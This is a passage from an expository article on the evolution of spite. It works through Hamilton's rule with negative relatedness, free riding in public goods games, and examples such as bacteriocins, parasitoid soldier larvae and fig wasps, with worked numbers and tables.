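(9 − N)/(N − 1) = 8/(N − 1) − 1.

In a population of five with two harmers, each harmer earns (1 + 27)/4 = 7 and each of the others earns (4 + 20)/4 = 6. At N = 9 both types earn the same, and at N = 17 harmers earn half a unit less than the others. Chalub and Souza's bounds for two-strategy games, which do not use relatedness, also give nine as the population size at which harmers lose their advantage.

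In a population of five, harmers earn one unit more than the others. Free riders in the public goods game have the same lead, so the same fixation formula applies. With exponential weights and w = 0.5, a single harmer has a 43% chance of taking over, compared with 20% for a neutral mutant. Once harmers have taken over, everyone earns 1 instead of 10.

Hamilton's phrase about harming another more is therefore incomplete as a condition. The harm is eight times the cost in a population of any size, but that is enough only in small ones. If we put R = −1/(N − 1) into Hamilton's rule, it becomes

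total harm/(N − 1) > C.

The left side is the average loss of everyone else, so selection favours the harmful act if the actor loses less than the others do on average. In this setting the rule is therefore equivalent to Schaffer's idea that selection maximises relative payoff, and a biologist who uses negative relatedness will make the same prediction as an economist who uses relative payoff.

### Withholding a contribution

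When r exceeds N, a player who withholds a unit loses r/N − 1, and each of the N − 1 others loses r/N. Hamilton's rule weights each of these losses by 1/(N − 1), so together they count for r/N. Subtracting the cost gives

r/N − (r/N − 1) = 1.

For four players and r = 6, the others lose 4.5 in total. One third of that is 1.5, and subtracting the free rider's cost of 0.5 leaves 1. This balance in Hamilton's rule equals the free rider's one-unit lead.

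The calculation also works when r is below N, although withholding then brings a gain instead of a cost. For four players:

| Multiplier | Change in own payoff | Change for each of the others | Weighted effect of the others' losses | Balance | Category, judged by payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.75 | +1 | Selfishness |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | Weak spite |
| 6 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | +1 | Spite |
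| 20 | −4 | −5 | +5 | +1 | Spite |

Hamilton distinguished weak spite, which does not reduce the actor's own fitness, from strong spite, which does. Below the threshold, most of the free rider's advantage can come from its own gain. Above it, the free rider also loses, so its advantage comes entirely from the others losing more.

In the previous example, selection stops favouring harming at a population of nine, but it favours withholding at any population size. A harmer takes 8 from one opponent at a time, or a total of 8 if it plays everyone and we average the results, so the harm per competitor shrinks as the population grows. Withholding a contribution reduces everyone's payoff at once. There are N − 1 victims, each with weight 1/(N − 1), so population size cancels.

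Chalub and Souza describe Hamiltonian spite as a decrease in one's own payoff followed by "a larger decrease of the competitor's payoff". They compare it with dumping, in which a firm sells below cost to drive its competitors out of business. Their description leaves out relatedness, and for the harmer in a population of 20 it would lead to the wrong conclusion about selection. The omission makes no difference in the public goods game, because the harm falls equally on every competitor. In that sense the game fits Hamilton's idea, provided that the costs in his rule are payoffs.

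Relatedness also explains the result for groups drawn at random from a larger population. A contributor pays one unit, and the group's n members receive r between them. The contributor is one of those n members, with a relatedness of 1 to itself and −1/(N − 1) to each of the others. On average its relatedness to the group is

(N − n)/[n(N − 1)].

Hamilton's rule then requires r times this average relatedness to exceed 1, which is the condition derived earlier from average payoffs. With groups of five in a population of ten, the average relatedness is 1/9, so r must exceed 9. If the group is the whole population, the average relatedness is zero, because the recipients are on average no more like the contributor than the population is. The benefit weighted by relatedness is then also zero, so it cannot exceed the cost however large r is.

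Taylor, Irwin and Day obtain the same average relatedness for groups that form at random, and also calculate it for the case where some offspring stay where they were born. In a population of 20 with five groups of four, average relatedness is 0.21 with complete mixing. It rises to 0.26 if half of the breeders are native to their group, which agrees with simulations. Higher relatedness does not necessarily help contributors, however. Gardner (2004) explains in *Developments in the theory of social evolution* that offspring who stay also compete with their relatives for places, and in the standard models this exactly cancels the effect of closer kinship.

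### Why Hamilton expected spite to be rare

Negative relatedness quickly approaches zero as a population grows. For selection to favour spite in a population of 100, an actor must do 99 times as much damage as it suffers, and in a population of 1,000 it must do 999 times as much. Conditions for spite are best in tiny populations, but Hamilton noted that these tend to die out, so biologists are unlikely to observe it there.

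An actor can make its relatedness to its victims more negative by choosing whom to harm. Avoiding close relatives helps only a little, as Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks point out, because almost everyone is a non-relative. Suppose an individual belongs to a clone of ten in a population of 1,000. Its relatedness to each of the ten, itself included, is 1. Relatedness averages zero across the population, so its relatedness to each of the other 990 is −10/990, or −1/99. Sparing the other nine clone members therefore makes spite no easier than it would be in a population of 100 without relatives.

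Hamilton thus thought that selection would favour spite only if the actor could reliably recognise dissimilar individuals and harm them with little or no loss of its own fitness. He also examined apparent examples of spite and found that selfishness explained them. Male bowerbirds wreck the bowers that other males build to attract females, but this reduces the success of rivals for the same mates. Before they pupate, mosquito larvae of the genus *Toxorhynchites* kill all the other larvae nearby without eating them. This protects them from being eaten as pupae, when they are helpless. The first corn earworm caterpillar in an ear of maize eats any that arrive later, even if there is enough food for several. Hamilton suggested that the habit evolved when ears of maize were smaller.

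### The 1971 model and the choice of victims

In 1971 Hamilton returned to the subject and considered animals that can directly recognise whether another individual carries the gene for spite. (Biologists now call such genes green-beard genes, after Richard Dawkins's example of a gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them favour others who have one.) Carriers harm only non-carriers, so the probability s that a victim is a carrier is zero, and relatedness R becomes −q/(1 − q), where q is the carriers' share of the population. R is −0.25 when carriers make up 20% of the population and −4 when they make up 80%, so it is most negative when few potential victims are left.

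It follows that spite spreads only if the carriers' share is above

C/(C + harm).

If a carrier loses 1 to take 8 from someone else, the threshold frequency of carriers is one ninth. Average payoffs give the same threshold if carriers leave each other alone and each earn 10 when they meet. In a population of 20, carriers earn less than the others on average if there are one or two of them, and more if there are at least three. Under Hamilton's 1971 threshold, whether selection favours spite thus depends on how common it already is, whereas for indiscriminate harm it depends on the size of the population.

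A single carrier makes up 1/N of the population, so its relatedness to the others is −1/(N − 1). This is the same as without recognition, because a lone harmer has no fellow carriers to spare. Its share of the population exceeds the threshold of one ninth exactly when there are fewer than nine members. As spite spreads, recognition makes it more advantageous, while the advantage of an indiscriminate harmer stays the same.

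*An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism*, by Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter, uses an example to show why the choice of victim matters. Two grey adults and two white adults have two juveniles each, and only four juveniles will survive to form the next generation. One grey adult gives up one of its juveniles to destroy both of a white adult's. Greys now have three of the five remaining juveniles, so they can expect 2.4 of the four places instead of 2. The actor can expect only 0.8 places instead of 1, so the greys' gain goes to the other grey.

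If the grey adult picked its victim at random from the other three, it would hit the other grey a third of the time, and the greys' expected share would be about 47%, less than the 50% they started with. Hamilton's rule leads to the same conclusion in both cases. The grey adult loses 1 and its victim loses 2, so the harm is favoured when the victim is white, with relatedness −1 (2 × 1 > 1), but not when the victim is random, with relatedness −1/3 (2 × 1/3 < 1).

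Lehmann and colleagues also consider a grey adult who gives up one juvenile so that the other grey can have five instead of two. Greys then have six of ten juveniles, which is again 60%. In 1975, E. O. Wilson explained spite by its benefit to the actor's relatives, while Hamilton explained it by the harm to dissimilar individuals. Lehmann and colleagues argue that both describe the same process, because in a population of constant size some individuals gain whatever others lose.

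Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks consider the red fire ant the most remarkable example of spite in social insects. Workers that carry a certain gene variant kill queens that lack it. This meets all of Hamilton's conditions, because the workers can tell which queens lack the variant, these queens are negatively related to them at that gene, and the workers are sterile, so they lose no offspring. Since the cost is zero, the threshold is also zero.

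Bacteria provide a case in which the cost is high. Many strains release toxins called bacteriocins, which kill other bacteria of the same species, and in *Escherichia coli* a cell has to die to release them. Members of the producer's own clone are immune. Gardner calculates the relatedness between a producer and its victims as

−ak/(1 − ak),

where k is the clone's share of the bacteria nearby and a is the proportion of competition that takes place among those neighbours. If the clone makes up a fifth of its neighbourhood and all competition is local, relatedness is −0.25, and a cell's death is worthwhile if it costs the victims more than four times as much. If only half of the competition is local, relatedness is about −0.11 and the required ratio is nine. If none is, relatedness is zero and producing the toxin never pays.

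With a = 1 and k = 1/N, Gardner's formula gives a relatedness of −1/(N − 1). Selection for spite therefore depends on the number of individuals who compete with one another, which may be much smaller than the number in the species. Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, conclude that the conditions for spite are less restrictive than biologists had assumed, and that earlier models in which selection favoured it had often assumed local competition without saying so. Hamilton's argument about population size is sound, but it does not by itself imply that spite is rare. Gardner adds that local competition makes it easier for a green-beard gene to start spreading. Among eight competitors, a single carrier makes up 12.5%, which is above the threshold of one ninth.

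### Early doubts

In 1979 the biologist S. I. Rothstein raised two objections to the idea that indiscriminate harm, the kind a free rider does, could evolve. Knowlton and Parker (1979) summarise them in *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*. Rothstein showed mathematically that spiteful traits would at first spread very slowly in all but the smallest populations. He also argued, without a model, that indiscriminate spite could never be evolutionarily stable even if it did spread.

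His point about speed is strong. Suppose that harming others in the earlier example lowers the harmer's payoff by only 0.05 instead of 1, so that selection favours it even in a population of 100. A single harmer then earns 9.95 and the others earn about 9.92. If the chance of reproducing is proportional to payoff, the harmer is only about 0.3% more likely to reproduce than each of its rivals. In a population of 100, an advantage this small will usually not save a new mutant from dying out by chance.

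The objection about stability does not hold in general, because an individual who stops harming when everyone else harms saves the cost but may still earn less than the others, and so fail to spread. Consider a population of five in which harming again costs 1. If everyone harms, everyone earns 1. An individual who stops earns 2, but the four others each now meet one opponent who does not harm them, and earn (3 + 9)/4 = 3. The individual who stopped has doubled its payoff but earns less than the others. Similarly, a lone contributor among free riders raises its own payoff when r is above N but still earns less than they do.

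Knowlton and Parker reached a similar conclusion with a model of animals that defend larger territories than they need. They found that spite can be evolutionarily stable but will be slight in large populations. Other biologists have since objected that such harm is selfish rather than spiteful.

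## Is withholding a contribution spite or selfishness?

In a group of four with a multiplier of 6, a player who withholds its unit while the others contribute lowers its own payoff from 5 to 4.5 but can expect more surviving offspring. Suppose each unit of payoff lets a player produce 200 juveniles, and only four juveniles have room to grow up. If everybody contributes, each player has 1,000 juveniles, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving, so each player can expect one surviving offspring. If one player withholds, it has 900 juveniles and each of the others has 700. There are now 3,000 juveniles instead of 4,000, so a juvenile's chance of surviving rises to 1 in 750. The player who withheld can expect 900/750, or 1.2, surviving offspring, and each of the others can expect 0.93.

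A player who withholds a contribution lowers its own payoff and lowers the others' payoffs more, which is spite if the effects are measured in payoff. But the player also gains surviving offspring at the others' expense, so withholding is selfish if the effects are measured in surviving offspring. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) argue for the second measure in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*. They conclude that harm aimed at nobody in particular is never spite, because selection favours it only if the actor gains.

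The same calculation for other multipliers, with four players of whom one withholds, gives these labels:

| Multiplier | Change in own payoff | Expected surviving offspring | Judged by payoff | Judged by offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.25 | 1.50 | Selfishness | Selfishness |
| 4 | 0 | 1.33 | Weak spite | Selfishness |
| 6 | −0.5 | 1.20 | Spite | Selfishness |
| 20 | −4 | 1.05 | Spite | Selfishness |

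The payoff-based label changes at r = N, where the rational choice also changes. The offspring-based label and the strategy that selection favours stay the same throughout. At r = 20, a player that withholds gives up 4 of the 19 units of payoff it would get by contributing, but still has 5% more surviving offspring.

### Two ways to count the same effects

In a population of constant size, gains and losses in surviving offspring must add up to zero. Lehmann and colleagues had built their analysis on this, and Patel and colleagues use it to explain why biologists disagree about the label. Their method assumes small effects, so let the player in the group of four withhold only a tenth of a unit. It then has 10 fewer juveniles and each of the others has 30 fewer. The group has lost 100 of its 4,000 juveniles, which leaves a tenth of a place free, and the four players share this almost equally.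 In surviving offspring, the effects are:

| | Player who withholds | Each of the other three | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer juveniles | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Less competition | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.10 |
| Total | +0.015 | −0.005 | 0 |

To find out whether a gene for withholding spreads, we weight each effect by the probability that the affected individual carries the gene. This probability is 1 for the actor and Q for another member of the group.

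We can treat the actor separately from everyone else and use only the totals in the bottom row. The gene gains 0.015 through the actor and loses 0.015Q through the others, so its net gain is 0.015(1 − Q).

Or we can keep the upper two rows separate and treat the freed tenth of a place as a benefit to the whole group, the actor included. A member drawn at random from the group is the actor one time in four, so it carries the gene with probability 1/4 + 3Q/4. The balance is then

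−0.01 − 0.09Q + 0.10 × (1/4 + 3Q/4) = 0.015(1 − Q).

Both calculations must give the same result, and in both withholding spreads. They differ when written in the form of Hamilton's rule. With the rows kept separate, the actor loses 0.01, and the harm of 0.09 to the others counts as a benefit of 0.03 because their relatedness to the actor is −1/3. This looks like spite. According to Patel and colleagues, the apparent benefit includes the actor's own share of the reduced competition, which this method counts as an effect on the victims, and does not come through relatedness.

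When the actor is kept apart, relatedness instead measures how similar the victims are to the actor compared with the individuals who were not harmed. If the actor picks victims at random, they are on average as similar to it as the unharmed individuals are, so relatedness is zero and Hamilton's rule contains only the actor's own gain or loss.

In general, if an actor gains g surviving offspring, the others together must lose g. If the actor does not choose among them, the gene gains g through the actor and loses gQ through the others, a net gain of g(1 − Q). Since Q is below 1, this is positive only if g is positive. So selection favours indiscriminate harm only if the actor ends up with more surviving offspring.

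In the earlier example, where a harmer gives up 1 to take 8 from someone else, the prediction is the same as with negative relatedness. The harmer removes 9 in total from the population and receives 1/N of the resulting reduction in competition. It gains overall if 9/N exceeds 1, which requires fewer than nine individuals. Only the explanation for why harming stops benefiting the harmer as the population grows is different. In this account, it is because the harmer makes up a smaller part of the population that benefits from the harm.

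Patel and colleagues credit a related observation to a 1979 comment by the economist Gordon Tullock. An animal that harms a competitor provides a public good for all the unharmed bystanders, who face less competition though they made no sacrifice. A player who withholds a contribution harms the rest of its group, and so provides a public good for the players outside it. The larger the population, the smaller the player's own share of that benefit.

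### Territories larger than an animal needs

The dispute began with Jared Verner's 1977 suggestion that selection might favour animals that defend more land than they can use, because doing so keeps others out. Knowlton and Parker described such "super-territories" as a form of indiscriminate spite, and their model can be used to check that description exactly.

In the version that Patel and colleagues reanalyse, animals claim territories until the available land runs out, and those left without land do not breed. Defending x units of land reduces an animal's number of offspring by a fraction ax. Extra land brings no benefit of its own, so an animal would maximise its own number of offspring by claiming as little as possible.

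Suppose that everyone else defends z units and that one animal takes an additional unit. Its offspring fall by a. The unit it took would have provided territories for 1/z other animals, each with 1 − az offspring. The population as a whole therefore loses

a + (1 − az)/z = 1/z.

If the offspring of all animals compete for land in the next generation, the actor's own offspring receive 1/N of the benefit of this reduction. Taking more land pays as long as 1/(zN) is greater than a, so territories grow until

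z = 1/(aN).

With a = 0.05, this is 2 units in a population of ten and 0.2 in a population of 100. Defending a territory of this size always reduces an animal's number of offspring by a fraction 1/N, which is 10% in the smaller population and 1% in the larger. This is why Knowlton and Parker found that the behaviour would be slight in large populations.

Patel and colleagues obtain a territory size of 1/(aN) by both methods of counting, and also when the population is divided into groups and only some offspring disperse between them. But when they separate the actor from the others, they find that territory size grows because a larger territory increases the number of the holder's own surviving offspring, until cost and benefit balance at 1/(aN). They conclude that the behaviour is selfish. When few offspring disperse, kinship between neighbours does not lead to smaller territories, because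 stronger competition among their offspring cancels its effect, as in the standard models of limited dispersal.

### Should the label describe the first effect or the final one?

Krupp had already defended the opposite convention in 2013. *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)* proposes classing behaviour by its primary effects, meaning the effects on the actor and those it interacts with before any change in competition. By this standard, withholding a tenth of a unit is selfishness at r = 3 but spite at r = 6, because there it leaves the actor with 10 fewer juveniles and the others with 30 fewer each.

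Krupp's main reason is that final effects always add up to zero over the whole population, so the total cannot distinguish help from harm. Lehmann and colleagues conclude from this that every spiteful trait is also altruistic towards someone. Krupp argues that this makes the categories useless for working out what a behaviour is adapted to do. His example is the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which releases iron-collecting molecules that benefit neighbouring cells and toxins that kill other bacteria nearby. Biologists expect selection to favour the iron-collecting molecules when neighbours are closely related and competition is widespread, and the toxins when neighbours are moderately related and competition is local.

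This is a good argument against adding up effects over everyone, but Patel and colleagues leave out bystanders and look only at the final effects on the actor and on the individuals it harms. Their method therefore also separates the toxins from the iron collectors. Their only remaining disagreement with Krupp is about the actor's own entry, which is either −0.01 or +0.015 in the table above.

Krupp defends the smaller number by arguing that changes in competition usually spread thinly over many individuals, while the actor and those it interacts with feel the primary effects in full. That is plausible for two animals fighting in a large population, but not for a public goods game played by the whole population, where there are no outsiders to share the effect. The benefit of reduced competition goes back to the same four players, and for the one who withholds, it is two and a half times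 the primary loss.

Using final effects has an awkward consequence, though. The same behaviour can change its label when only the surroundings change, and a model by Lehmann and colleagues shows how. The population consists of many groups of N adults, and their offspring either stay or migrate with probability m. Carriers of a gene for harming can recognise immigrants and attack them, which lowers the survival of both. Let C be the loss to the attackers' parent and D the harm to other parents. The parent gains on balance from its offspring's attacks if

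(1 − m)²(C + D)/N > C,

while selection favours the gene if

C/D < (1 − m)²/[N(1 − (1 − m)²)].

For groups of five and a cost of 15% of the harm, the first inequality holds if fewer than about 19% of offspring migrate, and the second if fewer than about 35% do. Harming immigrants is selfish below 19%. Between 19% and 35% the same behaviour is spiteful, because the parent loses but its relatives in the group gain enough for the gene to spread. Above 35% the behaviour disappears.

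Patel and colleagues want the label "spite" or "selfishness" to identify who benefits from the behaviour and thereby keeps it in the population, so the label can depend on migration. A biologist who wants the label to describe an animal's behaviour will find this strange.

The anthropologist Robert Boyd argued that much apparent spite is selfish because the actor benefits from reduced competition. In 2004, Andy Gardner and Stuart West replied that negative relatedness, measured among the actor's competitors, already includes this benefit, and that the benefit does not make the act selfish. West's later paper with Patel and Biernaskie counts the same benefit as the actor's own gain. The calculations in the two papers are compatible, but they assign the benefit to different terms.

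### Bacteria that kill their competitors

Under the stricter definition, an act is spiteful only if it leaves the actor with fewer surviving offspring and its victims are less similar to the actor than the individuals who benefit. Both conditions are easier to meet if the actor's relatives live nearby and compete with the victims, because the relatives then take over the places the victims lose.

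Gardner's formula gives the relatedness between a bacterium and its victims as −ak/(1 − ak), where a is the share of competitors that are local and k is the clone's share of those neighbours. Clone mates, with a relatedness of 1, therefore make up ak of a cell's competitors. A cell's average relatedness to all its competitors is zero, so its average relatedness to the other 1 − ak, its victims, must be negative.

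A cell that bursts to release a toxin leaves no offspring, so it cannot benefit from any reduction in competition. Its clone mates can, because they survive the toxin. Inglis, Brown and Buckling (2012) explain in *Spite versus cheats* that the gene for the toxin sits next to a gene for immunity. The toxin therefore harms only bacteria that lack these genes, and the benefit goes to bacteria that carry them.

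Gardner predicts that cells should invest most in toxins when their clone makes up an intermediate share of the neighbourhood. A very rare clone kills too few competitors to benefit noticeably, and a clone that fills the neighbourhood has no competitors left to kill. In an example with a simple form of costs and half of the competition local, investment peaks when the clone makes up about three quarters of the neighbouring cells.

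Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) tested these ideas in test tubes in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. They started every population with equal numbers of two strains, one that produces a toxin called pyocin S2 and one that is sensitive to it. In some populations, every tube contained both strains. In others, each tube contained only one strain, so the toxin never reached a sensitive cell.

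They also varied the scale of competition. To make it global, they mixed the contents of all tubes before choosing bacteria for the next round, which gave tubes with more growth a larger share. To make it local, they chose bacteria from each tube separately, so that a productive tube had no advantage. They repeated this for five rounds, with six replicates of each combination:

| | Local competition | Global competition |
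|---|---|---|
| Both strains in every tube | Toxin producers increased most | Toxin producers increased |
| One strain per tube | No clear change | The sensitive strain took over |

The sensitive strain grows faster when grown alone, which is why it won in the lower right cell. In mixed tubes, the toxin more than made up for the producers' slower growth.

Sharing a tube and the scale of competition both had statistically significant effects, but sharing a tube mattered much more. The effect of scale also tended to be larger with one strain per tube, where the toxin had no victims and local competition only prevented the faster strain from using its advantage. This part of the result is therefore of little use for judging whether a strain benefits from harming others.

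Gardner's formula gives a relatedness of zero under global competition, but it assumes that producers are rare in the population as a whole. Here they made up half of it, so their increase does not contradict the formula. Inglis and colleagues derive a condition that includes the producers' frequency. If competition is global, producers increase only when their share of the population exceeds the reduction in their own growth divided by the reduction in their victims' growth. For a toxin that slows the producer's growth by 1% and the victim's by 10%, the threshold is a share of 10%. If competition is entirely local, producers of the same toxin increase at any frequency.

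The experiment gives stronger evidence that the toxin harms others than that making it does much harm to the producer. When each strain grew alone, the producing strain grew more slowly than the sensitive strain, while a mutant that could not make the toxin did not. This suggests that making the toxin slows growth. But the 2012 paper found no significant difference in growth between the producing strain and the mutant when each grew alone. Only a few cells release the toxin at any one time, so even if release kills them, the strain's growth may barely slow. It is also unclear whether cells have to burst to release pyocin S2. If they do not, the case for calling its production spite is weaker than for the *Escherichia coli* toxins whose release kills the cell.

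If bacteria from different strains poison each other, fewer are left to damage the host. The review *The adaptive evolution of virulence* describes two experiments with toxin-producing parasites in which infections with several strains killed fewer hosts than infections with one. Gardner's theory predicts this pattern, but so would any theory in which bacteria kill each other, whether the killing is spiteful or selfish.

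### Soldiers inside a caterpillar

Some parasitoid wasps lay their eggs in or on another insect, which their larvae then eat. Gardner describes species in which a mother typically leaves one male and one female egg in a host. Both eggs divide repeatedly, one producing genetically identical brothers and the other genetically identical sisters. Some larvae develop early into soldiers, which never reproduce and kill siblings of the opposite sex. Most soldiers are female.

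A soldier kills her own brothers, yet in terms of selection they can be negatively related to her. Suppose that the two clones are equally large and that all competition is for food inside the host. Half of the competing larvae are then genetically identical to the soldier, and the other half are her brothers. Average relatedness among these competitors has to be zero, so if it is 1 for the sisters, it must be −1 for the brothers. This holds however many genes brothers and sisters share by descent, as long as they don't share all of them. Killing a brother leaves more food for the soldier's sisters, and because she is sterile, she loses no offspring by fighting.

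The soldier meets the strict definition of spite, since she leaves no offspring and benefits only through others. But the classification depends on whom we regard as the actor. Lehmann and colleagues follow copies of a gene through a whole clone instead of a single larva. The clone gives up some of its members and obtains more food for the rest, so they class soldier larvae and bacterial toxins as selfish. Similarly, a human body that loses skin cells to an infection makes no evolutionary sacrifice if it recovers and has children. Biologists who call a soldier spiteful are therefore treating each larva as a separate individual.

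### Male fig wasps

In some species of fig wasp, wingless males hatch, mate and die inside a single fig, while the mated females fly away to lay their eggs elsewhere. The males therefore compete for mates only with others in the same fig. They fight each other, and some have jaws strong enough to cut off a rival's head. Fights become much fiercer as the number of males in a fig falls.

Gardner noted in 2004 that the fighting could be spite, provided that males can recognise their brothers and attack only unrelated males, which nobody had tested. Patel and colleagues regard it as extreme selfishness if males cannot do this.

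A calculation shows how much depends on recognising relatives. Suppose a fig contains five males: an attacker, two of his brothers and two unrelated males. If he attacks an unrelated male, the victim loses one mating and the attacker loses 0.4 through injury or lost time. The females still mate, so the five males share the 1.4 matings freed, or 0.28 each. The attacker has a net loss of 0.12 matings. His two brothers gain 0.28 each, which counts as 0.28 in total because they share half of his genes by descent. Selection therefore favours the attack although the attacker himself loses, so it is spite even by the strict definition.

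If he cannot recognise his brothers, he still loses 0.12 and the other four males together gain 0.12. Their average relatedness to him is one quarter, so their gain counts for only 0.03, and selection opposes the attack. If an attack lost him only 0.2 matings, the males would share 1.2 matings and he would gain 0.04. Selection would then favour attacking as a selfish act, even if he could not recognise his brothers.

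With five males, selection favours attacking a random rival only if the attacker loses less than a quarter of what the victim loses. If males can recognise relatives, the limit for attacking an unrelated male rises to two thirds. Only attacks with losses between these two limits are spite in the strict sense, and an observer cannot tell from the fight itself whether a killing falls in that range. Fiercer fighting among fewer males is not decisive evidence of spite either, because the attacker's share of the freed matings grows as the number of males falls.

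### What depends on the label

Calling a free rider spiteful or selfish does not affect which strategy selection favours or how often a single free rider takes over. Biologists who disagree about the label at r = 6 will calculate the same fixation probability as long as they agree on how payoffs become reproductive weights.

The definition of spite affects what counts as evidence. If indiscriminate harm can be spite, biologists should look for it wherever few individuals compete, and they need to measure group size. If the harm must fall on less related individuals, they also have to show that the actor distinguishes among its rivals and does not benefit later. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* calls well-established examples of evolutionary spite extraordinarily rare, partly because a later benefit is so difficult to rule out. Psychologists use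 the word differently, for a person's willingness to accept a loss to make someone else worse off, whatever the effect on anyone's number of children.

Recognition may not be the only way to direct harm at less related individuals. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* presents a model in which individuals damage the environment that others will live in after their death. Doing so reduces their own fitness, and they do not discriminate between victims, but the behaviour can evolve even in local populations of 50. Hamilton's rule still has to hold, so the victims must be less related to the actor than those who benefit. In this model, that difference in relatedness has to come from where individuals and their descendants live. The conclusion that spite needs recognition therefore holds when an actor harms a random sample of its competitors, but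 not necessarily when distance and time determine who is harmed.

The definition of spite determines whether free riding in Chalub and Souza's public goods game belongs with the sterile soldier or the oversized territory. Under the strict definition, free riding is selfish at every value of r, like holding an oversized territory, because free riders do not choose their victims and their lower payoff comes with more surviving offspring. Chalub and Souza's comparison with dumping has the same ambiguity. Selling below cost is spiteful if we measure the firm's profit this year, and selfish if we measure its chance of outlasting its competitors.

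## Models in which spite competes with cooperation

In the public goods game, a free rider finishes one unit ahead of a contributor, however much good a contribution does. The philosophers Patrick Forber and Rory Smead changed one assumption, and in their game a harmful strategy competes better with cooperation the more good cooperation does.

### A larger benefit can favour spite

Forber and Smead (2014), in *An Evolutionary Paradox for Prosocial Behavior*, consider individuals who meet in pairs. A prosocial individual raises its partner's payoff from 1 to b. A spiteful individual withholds this benefit and also pays a cost a. Heydon (2023), in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, gives the payoffs as follows:

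| | Against a prosocial individual | Against a spiteful individual |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | b | 1 |
| Spiteful | b − a | 1 − a |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's delight. Being prosocial raises an individual's payoff by *a* compared with being spiteful, whatever its partner does, and payoffs are highest when both are prosocial. The earlier game, where a harmer gives up 1 to take 8 from its opponent, has the same structure.

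Everyone plays everyone else in a population of N. Since nobody plays against itself, a spiteful individual has one more prosocial partner than a prosocial individual has. That partner is worth b − 1, spread over N − 1 encounters, while the cost a applies to every encounter. The spiteful individual's average lead is therefore

(b − 1)/(N − 1) − a.

Selection favours spite if b is above a(N − 1) + 1. If the cost a is 0.1, this threshold is 3.4 in a population of 25 and 10.9 in a population of 100. In Forber and Smead's simulations, spite takes over a larger proportion of populations as b rises, and the effect is strongest in small populations.

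In a population of five with a cost of 0.5, the threshold is 3. The payoffs below are for three prosocial and two spiteful individuals. The last column gives the chance that a single spiteful mutant takes over in a Moran process with payoffs as weights.

| Benefit b | Prosocial payoff | Spiteful payoff | Single spiteful mutant takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 13% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 20% (neutral) |
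| 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 27% |
| 50 | 25.5 | 37.25 | 39% |

As b grows without limit, the chance approaches 2/N, or 40% here. In that limit, only the number of prosocial partners matters, and each spiteful individual has one more than each prosocial individual does.

Under the same rule, a higher multiplier in the public goods game increases both the harm done by withholding and the payoff the free rider loses by it. The free rider's lead over contributors stays at one unit, and its chance of taking over falls towards the neutral value. This differs from Forber and Smead's game, in which the harm grows but the loss to the player causing it stays the same.

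The paradox depends on how the cooperator's own reward changes as cooperation becomes more valuable. If the cost of spite were always a tenth of the harm, raising b would not change which strategy earns more, and selection would favour spite in populations of up to ten. A fixed cost is plausible when the benefit goes entirely to somebody else, as with a warning call, but less so for a common pot, where the contributor gets a share.

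### Selection that becomes too weak to matter

Forber and Smead give two reasons why a larger b helps spite. The first, which they call the spite effect, is the extra prosocial partner. The second, the nearly neutral effect, is that selection against spite weakens when everyone's payoffs are large, so chance decides more of the outcomes.

To isolate the nearly neutral effect, one version of the model calculates payoffs as if individuals could also meet themselves. Both types then have the same mix of partners, and a spiteful individual's payoff is lower than a prosocial one's by exactly the cost, a, so selection can no longer favour spite. But the relative disadvantage shrinks as b rises. If half of a population of 100 is spiteful and a = 0.1, spiteful individuals earn 6.7% less than the others at b = 2, 1.8% less at b = 10 and 0.2% less at b = 100. In the simulations, spite's chance of winning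 rises with b towards one half.

This effect comes from using payoffs as reproductive weights. With exponential weights, b drops out. The spite effect occurs under both rules but is stronger with exponential weights, because the lead in the formula above grows with b and larger payoffs do not dilute it.

### Costs and benefits of meeting one's own kind

Heydon tries to weaken the paradox by changing one entry of the payoff table at a time. In one model, two spiteful individuals who meet each lose an additional amount c, perhaps because they fight. In the other, two prosocial individuals who meet each gain an additional amount d, as hunters do if they can bring down larger prey together. Selection then favours spite if

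b > a(N − 1) + 1 + c × (number of spiteful individuals − 1)

in the model with the additional cost, and if

b > a(N − 1) + 1 + d × (number of prosocial individuals − 1)

in the model with the additional benefit.

Heydon treats both as partial solutions, but they work in different ways. In a population of 100 with a = 0.1, b = 26 is far above the usual threshold of 10.9. Even with an additional cost of 1, a single spiteful individual still does better than the prosocial ones, since it has no other spiteful individual to fight. Spite keeps this advantage as long as there are no more than 16 spiteful individuals. The additional cost therefore doesn't keep spite out, but selection tends to hold it at around one sixth of the population.

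With an additional benefit of 1, a single spiteful individual earns 25.9 and the prosocial individuals earn about 26.7, so selection removes it. Spite is favoured only if 16 or fewer prosocial individuals are left. A prosocial population is protected against a spiteful mutant until b exceeds 108.9, but a spiteful population is equally well protected against a prosocial mutant.

Larger values of b bring the paradox back in both models. When Heydon removes the spite effect, selection never favours spite, but at very high benefits spite may still win by chance in about half of all populations. Heydon concludes that the paradox remains in a weaker form. In Rafael Ventura's earlier paper, *The evolution of cooperation in finite populations with synergistic payoffs* (2019), the benefit depends on the number of prosocial individuals and falls as that number approaches the population size. A larger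 benefit then does not always favour defection.

### Spite that keeps its own population small

These models fix the population size, whereas Hamilton expected spite to destroy the populations in which it spread, comparing it to "a final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree". In 2013 Smead and Forber examined this argument with a model in which population size depends on density and payoffs. They found that unconditional spite can evolve in a finite population of any size if its cost is small enough to meet the familiar condition that N be smaller than harm/cost + 1. They also found that spite can sometimes stabilise itself by limiting growth.

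The 2013 model was deterministic, so a population could not die out by chance. *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations* (Smead and Forber, 2019) made chance extinction possible. In each generation, an individual reproduces with a probability equal to its average payoff plus 0.1, and dies with a probability equal to the population size divided by a carrying capacity. Spite reduces the opponent's payoff by 0.7, and its cost to the actor varies.

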